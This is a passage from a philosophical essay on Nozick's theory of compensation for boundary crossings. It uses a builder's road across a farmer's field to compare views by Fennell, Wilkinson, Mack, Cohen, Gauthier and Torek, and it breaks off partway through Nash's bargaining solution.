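Fennell (2013), in *Just Enough*, answered that the people who sell are not typical owners. Many have lost their attachment to the house or have a new job elsewhere. She imagines two identical houses whose owners value them at $200,000 and $300,000, and two buyers who would each pay $250,000. The buyers bid the first owner's house up to just under $250,000. The price would be the same if the second owner valued hers at $3 million, so it doesn't reflect her attachment.

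Her reply about gains from trade is that an owner gains from a sale only if the payment exceeds that owner's minimum price. A payment of $25,000 for the strip might include a $3,000 gain for a farmer who would have sold at $22,000, but it is $15,000 below the minimum price of the owner of this field.

Fennell also thinks some owners lose a definite prospect of an unusually good deal. She compares owning land to holding a lottery ticket, since any plot might turn out to be worth a fortune. Someone whose plot is essential to a large project is more like the holder of a winning ticket. If the government takes the plot for a project that private buyers would otherwise have carried out, the owner loses the chance to bargain with them.

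Fennell cautions, however, that nobody might have attempted the project without eminent domain, and that nobody can know whether a particular owner could have won a large share. She adds that an owner who would have been satisfied with fair market value might have asked for so much that she wrecked the project.

These doubts lower the probability of a deal, which the $55,000 calculation was meant to account for. A lottery ticket is worth something before the draw, even if it would have lost. But a court can look up the results of a lottery, whereas the builder's crossing prevents anyone from learning whether he would have paid.

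None of this shows that the taker should pay for the lost chance to bargain. Lee thinks governments can fairly leave it out of compensation, because eminent domain exists to stop owners from holding out for a share of the project's gains. As Fennell puts his argument, if nobody has a right to that surplus, an owner who doesn't receive it has had nothing taken from her. This argument is circular too, since it assumes that the owner had no right to hold out.

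Fennell's own, more careful position is that ownership generally includes the right to be "an eccentric, or an opportunist", and that eminent domain is an exception that needs a justification. The justification need not be full payment in money, because landowners might accept less than they could have bargained for in return for living in a society that can build the things they all use. She adds that this exchange breaks down if governments regularly take land from weaker people on behalf of powerful private parties. A private builder who wants a road for his own profit offers the owner of the field no such return, so he would need some other reason for not paying for her lost chance to bargain.

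### Where was the owner heading?

Even without a possible sale, it is not always clear what an owner's position would have been if no one had crossed her boundary. Nozick asks whether it matters if she would have suffered the same loss the next day anyway. He also raises, but puts aside, the question of owners whose fortunes were already changing.

The definition of full compensation refers to how the owner would otherwise have been, which suggests that the builder should restore her to where she was heading rather than to where she was. The two baselines often give the same sum, because an owner who foresees a change will already have allowed for it in her minimum price. The sums differ when she didn't foresee the change.

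Suppose a new irrigation channel was about to raise her minimum price from $40,000 to $52,000. The builder owes $40,000 if the baseline is her position just before the crossing, and $52,000 if it is the position she would have reached without it. If salt was seeping into the soil and would soon have lowered her minimum price to $28,000, he owes $40,000 on the first baseline, and $28,000 plus something for the last good harvest on the second. If a flood would have carried the strip away the next morning, he owes $40,000 on the first baseline and the value of one more evening with the land on the second.

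The owner's bargaining position can also change. Suppose the neighbour who would let the builder cross for $41,000 is about to leave and close his field to everyone. The owner can't get more than $41,000 for permission today, but next month she could get $70,000. If the lost sale counts as a loss at all, whether she has lost $41,000 or $70,000 depends on the baseline chosen. A builder who expects the change also has a reason to cross before it happens.

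Measuring her loss against where she was heading gives stranger results when another person would have caused the coming loss. Suppose a second builder would have bulldozed the strip the next day and paid her $40,000. The first builder still owes her $40,000, because she values having the road and $40,000 the same as having the whole field. But if the second builder would have left without paying, the first can argue that she was about to lose the strip for nothing. The first builder then owes her only for one day's use, and the second owes nothing because he never arrived.

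The first builder might even say that if he hadn't crossed on Monday, he would have crossed on Tuesday and fled. Nobody should accept this argument, and the natural fix is to exclude from the comparison anything that he or others had no right to do. But that requires a view about rights before anyone can calculate the loss, as counting the lost sale did.

Nozick also asks at what time to measure the owner's indifference between having the road with compensation and having neither. On the day the bulldozers arrive, it might take $40,000 to make her indifferent. Five years later she may have stopped noticing the traffic, and $30,000 might be enough. He observes that using the later date would encourage people to cross boundaries, since the hurt fades with time. Yet his later definition of full compensation depends on what she would say afterwards. If "afterwards" means the day she is paid,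 a builder who delays payment for five years saves $10,000.

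## When is full compensation enough?

Nozick made an exception for unproductive exchanges, in which the buyer doesn't have to share the gain with the seller. The buyer may pay just enough to leave the seller no worse off, or nothing if the seller loses nothing. Blackmail is the obvious example. If someone would pay $50,000 to keep an affair out of the newspapers, and the blackmailer would rather have the money than expose it, there is a surplus to divide, as there is with a field. But few people think the blackmailer should get a fair share of it.

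### Bread, silence and an ugly building

Nozick uses two tests to identify an unproductive exchange. One, which we can call the benefit test, is whether the buyer ends up better off than if the seller had nothing to do with him. A customer who buys bread from a baker does, but a man who buys a blackmailer's silence is only as well off as if the blackmailer had left him alone. Similarly, clients pay a protection agency to keep them safe from other people, but they pay a protection racket only to leave them alone.

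The benefit test isn't enough by itself. Nozick imagines a neighbour who plans to put up a hideous structure on his own land, which he has a right to do. The people next door might be better off if he didn't exist, since nobody else would want to build it. Yet Nozick says that if they pay him to give up the plan, the exchange is productive. He says the exchange is unproductive if the neighbour has no wish to build and draws up the plan only to sell his promise to drop it. The neighbour is then selling relief from a threat he would never have made if nobody could pay him to withdraw it. The same is true if he offers the promise to other neighbours on the street.

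The other test is whether the seller has any reason to do the thing apart from the hope that someone will pay him not to. An exchange is unproductive only if it fails both tests.

To check the result, Nozick considers a ban on selling promises not to build. If everyone knew about the ban, the insincere neighbour would forget about his plan, and the people next door would keep both their view and their money. Nozick thinks an exchange can hardly be productive if banning it would leave one party no worse off. A ban on paying the sincere neighbour would leave them worse off, because he would build.

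Asking instead what would have happened without the seller leads to puzzles. Another blackmailer might have found the same secret and demanded more, in which case the victim is better off with the one he has. Nozick mentions this in a footnote but decides that a more exact statement is not worth the effort. *The Earnings Thesis* (Wilkinson 2003), a master's dissertation, recommends asking what would have happened if such sales were banned. A ban on selling silence would stop the second blackmailer too. This test also gives a sensible answer when the seller is the buyer's own father, without whom the buyer would not exist.

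Wilkinson also notices that these sellers depend on bluffing. Carrying out the threat would take at least a little trouble and gain them nothing, so a victim who knew their real preferences would refuse to pay. This suggests treating an unproductive exchange as a kind of fraud, in which the seller misrepresents what he wants. Wysocki (2024), in *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud, and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*, treats unproductiveness and fraud as separate grounds for a ban, and argues that Nozick can consistently use both.

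Keeping deception separate from the motive of being paid off seems right. A blackmailer might admit that he has no interest in publishing but say he will do it anyway to keep his other victims paying. He has deceived nobody, but his only motive is still to be paid off, by this victim or another.

### The price of a secret

The exception also covers sellers who are less contemptible than blackmailers. Nozick imagines an author whose research turns up a secret about someone. Including it in his book would add $10,000 to his expected royalties, and the subject would pay $50,000 to keep it out. Nozick says the author may charge for leaving it out, but only the $10,000 he gives up.

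The surplus here is $40,000, and the subject keeps all of it. Nozick called the same division unfair when the builder kept the whole gain from a road.

What the author gives up includes anything others would pay him to reveal the secret, but not what anyone would pay for his silence. If a newspaper would also pay $15,000 for the story, he may charge $25,000.

| Seller | What silence costs him | Most the subject would pay | Most he may charge |
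|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer with no other use for the secret | $0 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Author | $10,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Author with an offer from a newspaper | $25,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |

Nozick adds that a writer who delights in revealing secrets may charge differently, presumably because he also gives up that delight by staying silent. A racketeer who enjoys his work may not charge for lost enjoyment, since morality forbids him to beat people up whether or not anyone pays him to stop. Nozick contrasts his view with that of the anarchist economist Murray Rothbard, who would have made blackmail legal on the ground that the blackmailer sells a service and threatens no violence.

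In the author's case, Nozick divides the price into a part that covers a real cost and a part that doesn't. Wilkinson shows that without this division, a robber could demand money in return for neither shooting his victim nor publishing his own memoirs. Because the memoirs would earn him a small fee, he has a genuine reason to publish them, and the combined offer would pass the motive test. Once we divide the price, he can charge only for withholding the memoirs, and the victim can avoid even that charge by letting him publish.

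But dividing the price makes the sincere neighbour's case harder to understand. Suppose the figures are the same as in the author's case: the structure is worth $10,000 to him, and the people next door would pay $50,000 to be spared it. Like the author, he has his own reason to go ahead and sells nothing but relief. Nozick calls the neighbour's exchange productive, which suggests that the neighbour may bargain for some of the $40,000 difference while the author may not, but Nozick doesn't explain why the two cases differ.

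### What the driver is owed

Nozick introduces unproductive exchange to explain what people owe to someone they forbid to take risks, such as the epileptic driver, who would have to spend $3,000 a year on taxis if he couldn't drive. Nozick first allows him full compensation, but two pages later he says the neighbours have to make up only for the disadvantage they impose on him.

The driver has his own reasons for driving, so he passes the motive test, but his neighbours gain nothing by Nozick's benefit test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on Nozick's view, people who stop a risky act do not really benefit. They only make it less likely that someone will harm them, so there are no benefits to divide and no need to negotiate. By that reasoning alone, the neighbours might owe the driver nothing, but they owe him something because the ban puts him at a disadvantage.

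Nozick's principle of compensation applies when people, for their own security, forbid someone to do something that only might harm others. They must compensate that person for any disadvantage the prohibition causes. Disadvantage is measured against the normal situation, not against how well off the person would otherwise have been.

Suppose the driver also loses a job as a courier and takes an office job that pays an ordinary wage, but $4,000 a year less. It would now take $7,000 a year to return him to his original indifference curve. But Nozick says that losing the most profitable option is not a disadvantage if a person still has other good ones. The neighbours therefore owe the driver only the $3,000 for taxis.

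Requiring compensation only for disadvantage can allow bans that cost more than they are worth. If the neighbours value their extra safety at $5,000 a year, they will pay the driver $3,000 for his disadvantage to keep him off the road, although he loses $7,000. If they had to compensate him fully, they would let him drive. Nozick says that a ban will not go ahead if it would disadvantage some people more than it benefits others, because those who want it will not pay enough. But that does not prevent this ban, because the driver's disadvantage is smaller than the neighbours' benefit even though his full loss is larger.

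Nozick kept the principle narrow because a wider one would require compensation where none is owed. Someone who stops another person from playing Russian roulette on him owes that person nothing. People who live near a factory also owe its owner nothing if they forbid him to use an efficient but dangerous process.

Nozick first tried to separate playing roulette on others and using a dangerous manufacturing process from driving by pointing out that almost everyone drives. But roulette can also be described as having fun, and using the dangerous process as earning a living, and almost everyone does those things. Whether a ban disadvantages someone depends less on how we describe the act. A manufacturer who has other profitable processes is not disadvantaged by a ban on the dangerous one, but someone with no other way to earn a living would be, and Nozick allows that perhaps others should compensate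 him. He says the same of a man who can enjoy himself only by playing roulette on others with a gun of 100,000 chambers.

Nozick admits that he has left the principle vague, but thinks something like it will do. In the MIT doctoral dissertation *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, Rabinowitz (1978) argues that no principle of this kind can work. Rabinowitz accepts Nozick's ban on aggression for the sake of argument and attacks two of his other assumptions. The first is that we should treat each risky act as an isolated event in which one person subjects another to a risk. In fact, everyone bears risks from many people at once and creates risks for others. The second is that a correct principle must be one that any person could enforce alone, without a government.

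Rabinowitz would instead choose public rules about who may take which risks, according to how close the rules come to achieving some overall result. He thinks there must also be principles, perhaps democratic ones, for deciding who may make these rules, because no individual has the right to impose them on everyone else.

He may well be right about who should decide. But a public rule that keeps epileptics off the road still leaves them without cars, and whoever makes it must choose whether to pay this driver $7,000, $3,000 or nothing.

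### Harm that violates no right

Nozick's principle of compensation covers acts that might "harm" others, and the philosopher Eric Mack thinks this word is important. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, which accompany his 2026 revision of the entry, he finds it astonishing that almost nobody has noticed that Nozick does not write "might violate rights". Mack says this wording makes possible Nozick's claim that others may suppress blackmail if they duly compensate the blackmailer.

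An author who reveals an affair harms the person who had it, but he might not violate anyone's rights. If the principle covered only acts that might violate rights, it would give nobody a reason to stop him.

Mack says the stance on blackmail has implications that should have made Nozick uncomfortable, and the wider wording would also cause trouble elsewhere. A baker who opens a shop across the street from another baker harms him, and he might pay her a good deal to stay away. But nobody thinks he may forbid her to open as long as he compensates her for any disadvantage. Nozick can't have thought so either, since he says in a footnote that lowering someone's utility raises the question of prohibition only if it also crosses a boundary. If "harm" in the principle means harm that crosses a boundary, the two passages are consistent, but the principle no longer covers blackmail. Nozick could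 still call the author's $50,000 unfair, but he would need another reason for preventing the author from charging it.

Mack had already criticised the idea of unproductive exchange in "Nozick on Unproductivity: The Unintended Consequences" (1981). Wilkinson reports one of his cases, in which customers boycott a shop to make the shopkeeper change his employment policy. They are bluffing and would come back even if he refused. Mack seems to think that if the shopkeeper gives in, the exchange is as unproductive as paying for a blackmailer's silence, because without these customers he would have set up shop elsewhere.

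Wilkinson agrees with the verdict but not the reason. Nobody can say where the shopkeeper would be if his customers had never existed, or whether customers in another town would have held the same views. The comparison should start when the boycott was due to begin. If boycotts were impossible, these customers would have kept buying from him, so by giving in he gets only what he would have had anyway.

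The case is awkward for Nozick, because people are normally free to shop where they like and to say why. But the motive test rules out only customers who are bluffing. Those who really would rather shop elsewhere than support the policy pass it, because they have a reason to stay away that does not depend on being paid. The two groups are hard to tell apart in practice, since any rule that depends on motives encourages people to fake them. A neighbour who hopes to be paid not to build, for example, will order bricks to make the plan look sincere.

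### Does a landowner sell anything?

The exception could undo Nozick's whole argument if it applied to land. If the owner of the field had never existed, the ground would still be there, and the builder could have put his road across it without paying anyone. Compared with that, he gains nothing by buying her permission. If this were the only test, most landowners, including any humans whose land digital minds might want, would have no claim to a share of the gains. An owner could claim something for improvements, for instance if she had drained the strip and saved the builder $15,000 on foundations.

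The reply that someone else would have owned the field is no better than a blackmailer's excuse that somebody else would have found the letters. Mack, whom Wilkinson quotes on this point, says that buying from that other owner would then be unproductive as well.

The owner who farms the field passes the motive test. She wants the crops and the quiet, so she has reason to keep the builder off whether or not he offers her money. If selling permission were banned, she would refuse it, and the builder would be worse off because he would have to take the route that costs him $100,000 more.

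The case is different for a speculator who hears about the road, buys a strip of waste ground in its path for $25,000 and leaves it unused. He doesn't mind a road there. If nobody could sell permission, he would have no reason to refuse it, and the builder would be better off. Nozick's standard requires only that the speculator be left no worse off. If the road destroys the strip's resale value, the builder must pay him $25,000 and keeps the other $75,000.

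| | Farmer | Speculator |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to refuse the road if nobody could pay | Crops, quiet and the view | None |
| Full compensation | $40,000 | $25,000 |
| Most the builder would pay | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Fair price | Whatever they agree between $40,000 and $100,000 | $25,000 |

The speculator might have a better case if he did something useful, such as keeping the strip clear while the owners on either side put up barns. He would then have saved the builder the cost of knocking a barn down, and he and the builder could reasonably bargain over that saving.

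If we used only the motive test, we would condemn too many people. A bookseller fails it because he doesn't want to read most of his stock and would have no reason to keep it if nobody could buy it. Wilkinson quotes Mack's complaint that the theory shows a "Marx-like aversion" to people who value goods as commodities. But the bookseller passes the benefit test, because his customers would have access to fewer books without him. The speculator in waste ground fails both tests.

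Most owners are less clear-cut than the farmer and the speculator. Suppose a woman grazes one goat on the strip, and $500 would make up for the lost grass. If any reason for refusing entitles an owner to more than compensation, the speculator could qualify by buying a goat. If we treat her as Nozick treats the author, she may charge only $500. But then it is hard to see why we should treat the farmer differently. The farmer gives up $40,000 by allowing the road, just as the author gives up $10,000 by keeping quiet, and both would accept compensation for that loss alone if they could get no more.

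Wilkinson accepts this result and applies it to every sale. If charging more than $40,000 for permission were banned, the farmer would still sell and the builder would be better off, so the part of the price above $40,000 fails the same test as blackmail. Wilkinson concludes that neither side of an exchange is entitled to more than the least that would have induced them to make it. He finds some support in Locke, who thought that a man willing to sell his horse to one buyer for £40 robs a second buyer of £10 if he exploits that buyer's desperate need for a horse by charging £50.

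Nozick could not have accepted that a seller may fairly charge only the least he would take. A baker who would sell a loaf for $2 could not then fairly charge $3, and Nozick's complaint that full compensation divides the benefits of exchange unfairly would apply to no exchange at all. To keep both that complaint and his limit on what an author may charge to leave a secret out of a book, he has to explain why the owner of a field may charge more than his minimum when the author may not.

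The best explanation is that the benefit test is ambiguous. Nozick sometimes asks how the buyer would fare if the seller did not exist, and sometimes how he would fare if the seller existed but had nothing to do with him. The answers are the same for blackmail, because the author gives his subject only the privacy the subject would have had if the author had left him alone. But they differ for land. If the farmer had nothing to do with the builder, she would still own her field and he would still have no road. So when she sells him permission, she gives him something he would otherwise lack, and the two may bargain over the price.

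This version is more favorable to some idle owners. The speculator bought his strip because of the road, so he can hardly claim to have had nothing to do with the builder, but someone who inherited waste ground years ago and never used it can. If that heir didn't exist, the builder would cross for free, but if he existed and kept to himself, the builder would have no right to cross. Nozick's two ways of putting the test therefore give opposite results for him.

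The explanation also assumes that the field is rightfully the farmer's. If she had only fenced off ground that anyone was free to walk on, leaving the builder alone would mean taking down the fence, and her permission would be worth no more than a blackmailer's silence. Her claim to more than $40,000 therefore depends on how people can come to own unowned things.

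## Who has a claim to the gains, owner or taker?

Suppose the field is rightfully the farmer's, and the builder owes her at least $40,000 for crossing it. He may still say that the other $60,000 is his because he made it. He saw the need for a road, raised the money and took the risk that nobody would use it, while she only owned the field. The $40,000 already covers the loss of her crops, quiet and view, so another $30,000 could only be a reward for being able to refuse.

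The example of the neighbour's field seems to support his view. If the neighbour will let him cross for $41,000, the farmer's share of the surplus falls from perhaps $30,000 to at most $1,000. The road would take the same land from her and make the same noise with or without the neighbour's offer, so the extra $29,000 doesn't seem to pay for anything she provides.

### What did the builder create?

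The builder is confusing the value of a road with the value of this route. With the same plan and effort, he could have built along the next-best route for $100,000 more. Suppose he would still have made a profit of $300,000. The farmer has no claim to any of that profit. Crossing her field raises his profit by $100,000 and costs her $40,000, and the net gain of $60,000 comes from the position of her land at least as much as from his plan.

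She didn't create the $60,000 on her own either, since her field saves no one money until someone wants a road. Each of them can truthfully say, "Without me there would be no gain." If that gave each a claim to all of it, their claims would total $120,000.

Nozick's theory gives little support to the builder's claim to the gains. In his seventh chapter, he considers the idea that people own whatever value they create, and replies that nobody has devised a workable property system on that basis.

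The builder also objects that the farmer's share only rewards her for being able to refuse, but most ordinary sales would be wrong by that standard. Suppose a plumber who would come out for $80 charges $150 on a Sunday night because nobody else is answering the phone. The $80 already covers his time, petrol and spoiled evening, and he gets the other $70 only because the customer has no alternative. Yet few people think the customer may force him to do the job for $80.

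The $80 covers the plumber's work, just as the $40,000 covers the farmer's crops. So he has no stronger claim to extra money than she does, even though he works and she only steps aside. If people have no claim to more than the least they would have accepted, neither of them may charge extra.

Most of the builder's $60,000 is also more than he needed, since he would have crossed this field even if it had saved him only $45,000. A principle that lets people keep only what it takes to get them to act would give the surplus to neither the farmer nor the builder.

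The farmer can also say that the power to refuse is part of what she owns, since Nozick treats ownership as a right to decide. On this view, the $30,000 is the price of a decision that was hers to make, just as the plumber's evening was his. That right entitles her to bargain, but it doesn't guarantee she would have bargained well. If she was impatient and would have settled for $42,000, she lost only $2,000 of the surplus when the builder didn't ask.

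### Could the gain belong to nobody?

Wilkinson, who likened the surplus from a sale to a blackmailer's fee, has another reason for denying that Nozick's theory gives anyone a right to it. On his account, people become entitled to things by earning them, which requires giving up time and effort or property. The farmer gives up $40,000 worth of enjoyment, so she earns $40,000. The builder also earns no more than he gives up, so nobody has earned the $60,000 surplus. Wilkinson points out that Nozick can't call this lopsided, because it treats both sides alike.

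One difficulty concerns people who work for themselves. A man who would shake trees all afternoon for ten coconuts may get twenty. Wilkinson denies that he has earned only ten, because work has an aim that can't be divided like a sum of money. Someone building a hut has no use for half a hut, and someone gathering food to stay alive won't settle for less than he needs. But this doesn't explain why the man owns the coconuts he could have done without.

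Wilkinson also has to answer Nozick's best-known example, in which a million people each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. He ends up with $250,000, and Nozick asks who could complain, since everyone paid willingly. Wilkinson replies that the fans choose to give up their money but merely accept that it goes to Chamberlain. They would have no complaint if he didn't keep it, as long as they saw him play. That may be true of the fans, but Chamberlain would have a complaint, because he agreed to play on certain terms and taking the money from him afterwards changes them.

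Wilkinson suggests that if nobody has earned the surplus, it becomes unowned. The buyer and seller will usually be holding it, so they can claim it unless others have grounds to object. In the road case, the builder is holding it, because he has the road and hasn't paid. He would then keep the $60,000 just because he happened to be holding it. If he had paid $100,000 in advance, the farmer would be holding the surplus instead. To settle who should keep it, we need to know when someone may take an unowned thing and keep what it yields.

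### Taking what nobody owns

Locke thought that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them, provided that they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Nozick doubts the part about labour. If he pours a can of tomato juice into the sea, he says, it isn't clear why he should gain the sea rather than lose the juice. He puts more weight on Locke's condition. Under his version of it, the Lockean proviso, nobody gains permanent ownership of an unowned thing if this worsens the position of others who can no longer use it freely.

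Fencing off land can deprive other people of its use and of the chance to claim it for themselves. Nozick counts only the loss of use under the proviso, because counting the lost chance might rule out ownership altogether. Suppose the lost chance does count, and there are ten plots and eleven people. The tenth person to claim a plot leaves the eleventh with nothing to claim, so the tenth claim is invalid. But then the ninth person took the last plot that anyone could validly claim and left the tenth with nothing, so the ninth claim is invalid too, and so on back to the first.

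Someone whose fence leaves others worse off may still keep the land if he fully compensates them for the loss, and he owes them nothing more. The French socialist Charles Fourier held that civilization had deprived people of the freedom to hunt, gather and graze animals, and that society therefore owed everyone a guaranteed minimum. Nozick answers that society would owe this only to people who had lost more from civilization than they had gained.

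In *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, the philosopher Cohen (1986) describes a man who encloses a public beach, clears up the litter and charges a dollar a day. Every visitor prefers the clean beach at a dollar to the dirty beach for free, so he has satisfied the proviso. He would still satisfy it if he raised the price until visitors barely preferred the new arrangement, which would give him almost the whole gain.

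This is hard to reconcile with Nozick's fourth chapter, where he objected to a rule that gave takers the whole gain. The usual answer is that the field had an owner but the beach did not. The visitors were free to use the beach but had no right to exclude others. They therefore had no permission to sell, so the man with the fence didn't skip a negotiation with them, as the builder did with the farmer.

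This makes the chapters consistent, but it oddly gives the visitors a claim strong enough that the man must compensate them for any loss, yet too weak for them to ask for part of what he gains. Nozick's only reason for letting the taker have the whole gain here would be that the beach began as nobody's, so the result would depend heavily on describing the beach that way.

The proviso also limits what owners may charge. If all the water holes in a desert dry up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes, even though the drought wasn't his fault. Nozick thinks the man's property right never extended that far, so the emergency doesn't have to override it. But a researcher who makes a new drug out of common chemicals may set his own terms for selling it, because the sick are no worse off than if he had never touched the chemicals.

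Like the researcher, the builder had the idea that made something valuable. But his road keeps everyone else from using the farmer's strip, whereas others could still get the chemicals the researcher used. Nozick thinks patents should expire after roughly the time somebody else would have taken to make the same invention. By the same reasoning, if the builder's claim depends on his having thought of the road first, it should last only until someone else would have thought of it.

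### First come, first served

Cohen objects that the proviso gives too much to whoever acts first. In his example, with numbers in place of the letters he uses for harvests, Ann and Ben live off the same open land and each get 50 bushels of wheat a year. Ann encloses the land, leaving Ben too little to live on, and offers him 50 bushels a year to work for her. She organizes the work well, and the land now yields 160 bushels, of which Ben gets 50 and Ann gets 110.

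Ben has as much wheat as before, so Ann has satisfied Nozick's proviso and may keep the whole gain of 60 bushels. (Cohen sets aside that Ben now has to take orders, though he thinks libertarians should mind it.) But Ben may be as good at organizing as Ann, or better.

| | Ann's bushels | Ben's bushels |
|---|---|---|
| The land stays open | 50 | 50 |
| Ann encloses it | 110 | 50 |
| Ben encloses it first and is as good an organizer | 50 | 110 |
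| Ben encloses it first and is a much better organizer | 120 | 120 |

Cohen asks why Ben should have to accept "a doctrine of 'first come, first served'". Ben may have thought of fencing the land himself and decided against it out of regard for Ann. Nozick's proviso ignores this because it compares Ben's position only with what it would have been if the land had stayed open. It even lets Ann keep the land when both of them would have been better off if Ben had taken it instead.

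Suppose instead that only Ben knows how to raise the harvest, and he agrees to do it for the same 50 bushels because he would otherwise starve. Under the proviso, Ann still keeps the other 110, although she contributed only a fence. So the proviso doesn't reliably reward people who create value, and the builder can't use it to show that the $60,000 belongs to whoever had the plan.

If only Ann can raise the harvest, Ben loses nothing when she takes the land first. Cohen says Ben might still have a claim if the two of them owned the land jointly from the start. Ann would then need his consent, and he might hold out for 30 of the extra 60 bushels. Cohen complains that Nozick assumes the land started out unowned and open to anyone to take. The complaint is mostly fair, though Nozick remarks that people who believe in collective property also need to explain how a group came to own its land,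 which Cohen's example doesn't do.

Mack has tried to defend Nozick with a "self-ownership proviso". Palomino Flores (2020) argues that the proviso doesn't answer Cohen, because a system of collective property could also satisfy it.

Cohen doesn't think a stricter version of Nozick's proviso would solve the problem. If Ben may complain whenever he would have done better under some other reasonable arrangement, then somebody will have a complaint about every economic system, so no system will be legitimate.

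His objection is a problem for the farmer's claim as well as the builder's. On Nozick's account, whoever first fenced her field owed at most full compensation to the people who used to walk there. Yet she wants more than that from the builder. If being first was a poor reason for that earlier person to keep the whole gain, it is also a poor reason for later owners to have the power to refuse. She may have a better reason, such as having paid for the field with her own earnings, but then she is no longer relying on the proviso.

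### Gauthier on taking advantage

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from what self-interested people would rationally agree to. Their agreement depends on what each person has before bargaining, and Gauthier says nobody may start with gains made by taking advantage of others. His version of the proviso forbids people to improve their own situation by worsening someone else's.

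Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, explains that Gauthier compares how each person fares with how they would fare in the other's absence. A man who dumps waste into a river leaves a woman who fishes downstream worse off than she would be without him. But he is no better off than he would be without her, so he isn't gaining at her expense, and Gauthier's proviso allows the dumping.

Gauthier requires full compensation in some situations and a market price in others. In the passages that Torek quotes and summarizes, they are these:

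- Before there is exclusive property, someone who grows a crop has a right to the fruits of her labour, but others may take them if they pay full compensation for her effort and for the use she intended to make of the crop. If it is worth $400 to her and $1,000 to a neighbour, he may take it for $400.
- Once people intend to trade, they must also pay full compensation for the costs they impose on one another. The man upstream now has to pay for the fish he kills, because their loss makes the woman readier to buy his.
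- Where someone has exclusive use of land, others must offer her terms that she voluntarily accepts. Gauthier says explicitly that full compensation is no longer enough.

To justify exclusive use, Gauthier imagines an islander named Eve who wants part of the island for her family. If she can count on keeping the others out, she can farm a small plot intensively and leave them the rest. They may then do better than when everyone used the whole island, and they can also trade with her. So the farmer can also answer the complaint that she is merely in the way by saying that her field might not have been worth draining and planting unless she could keep people off it.

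### Who should keep the rent?

Gauthier doesn't think owners have a right to everything that buyers will pay them. Economists use "rent" for the part of a payment that exceeds what it takes to bring something to market, whether or not it involves land. Gauthier connects rent with scarcity, since a seller can charge more when buyers can't get the thing elsewhere. Eric Mack's *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent* (1992) discusses the case of Chamberlain. If he would play for about $30,000, about $220,000 of his $250,000 is rent, leaving aside what it took to make him train.

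Gauthier holds that nobody has a right to rent before people agree on how to divide it, and he proposes a bargaining rule for doing so. Anything the farmer receives above $40,000 is rent, so Gauthier would agree with the builder that she has no prior right to it.

But the gains don't go to the builder by default. Mack points out that buyers can receive rent too. If the fans would have paid $300,000 to see Chamberlain, they get $50,000 more than they give up. If rent has to come from scarcity, buyers receive it only when they are scarce, but the builder is scarce here because the farmer has no other builder to deal with. Mack adds that an entrepreneur's profits are also rent, received for knowledge nobody else has yet. That would include anything the builder makes from seeing the need for a road first.

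A ban on rent would also make it harder to decide who gets what. Mack asks how Chamberlain would choose between Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Shreveport if no team could offer him more than $30,003. Likewise, if the farmer could accept only $40,000, the builder and a pipeline company might both offer it, and she couldn't tell which valued the strip more. This is a good reason to let the price rise, but a weaker reason to let her keep all the money, since a tax could take most of it and still leave her better off with the higher offer.

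Some people have wanted such a tax because they thought neither owners nor developers create the value of land. Mack quotes the British liberal L. T. Hobhouse, who reported with approval the view that "the community creates the site value" and should get it back. The farmer's strip is valuable partly because there are towns at either end of the road, and neither she nor the builder put them there. If the gain belongs to whoever created it, much of it may therefore belong to the public.

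### Liberties without rights

Torek argues that Gauthier never shows that Eve has an exclusive right to her land. Gauthier first asks whether Eve violates the proviso by seeking exclusive use. If exclusive use means that others have a duty to keep off, Torek says, the question makes no sense, because only actions can violate a moral principle. If it means only that others do keep off, Gauthier hasn't shown that they must.

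Torek imagines an islander, Proudhon, who takes some of Eve's crop and compensates her for her labour and her intended use of it. She is no worse off than if he had never existed, so he hasn't violated the proviso. Her intended use included selling to other people, so he has to make up for what she could have earned from them. But he needn't pay any higher price that she could have demanded from him alone. The builder and the farmer in the road case are arguing about that higher price.

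In some cases the taker need not pay. Suppose one woman grows corn on the richest soil, leaving another with poorer soil. The second woman can't eat corn, but she takes the crop and burns it on her own plot to add its minerals to the soil. She has only got back what she could have used if the first woman hadn't been there. By Gauthier's test she hasn't taken advantage of anyone, and she owes nothing for the crop.

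Torek finds the same gap in Nozick's theory. Even if someone harms nobody by fencing off land, it doesn't follow that others wrong her by climbing over the fence. Nozick argues that private property makes people better off in general, but that doesn't show who should own which field. The argument is also hard to reconcile with his view that nobody may hand out benefits and then demand payment for them. If a libertarian closes the gap by treating any interference with someone's use of land as aggression, he assumes the right to exclude others that he set out to prove.

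If Torek is right, the farmer can't base her power to refuse on the builder's duty not to harm or exploit her, so she needs another argument. But the builder would have no right to keep her off the road either. She could return his $40,000, plough up the asphalt and plant wheat. She would be no better off than if he had never existed, so by Gauthier's test she wouldn't have taken advantage of him. To stop her, he might have to offer her part of the $60,000, and her share would depend on how hard it was to keep her tractor off the road.

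## How large would a fair share be?

It is hard to call a share fair if it depends on how easily the farmer can plough up asphalt. Economists and philosophers have proposed more general rules for dividing the gains from an agreement. In the simplest case, the best-known rules all give the owner half of the $60,000 surplus, which would make the price of permission $70,000. But the rules rest on different reasoning, and they give different answers in more complicated cases.

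### Three rules for two people

The American mathematician John Nash set out the most influential rule in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He imagined two highly rational people who know each other's preferences and are equally skilled at bargaining. The disagreement point is what each of them has if they strike no bargain. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over that point.

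For the road, the disagreement point is an untouched field and no payment. At a price of p thousand dollars, the owner gains p − 40 and the builder gains 100 − p, so Nash's rule picks the price that maximizes (p − 40) × (100 − p). The product peaks at 900 when the price is $70,000, compared with 800 at either $60,000 or $80,000.

It isn't obvious why anyone should care about the product of two gains, and Nash didn't start from it. He started from conditions that he thought a solution should meet, and showed that only this rule meets them all:

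- The parties don't settle for one agreement if another would be better for both.
- If their positions are mirror images of each other, they gain equally.
- Ruling out agreements that they wouldn't have chosen anyway makes no difference to the one they choose.
- The result doesn't depend on the units in which we measure each person's utility, just as a room is no warmer in Fahrenheit than in Celsius.

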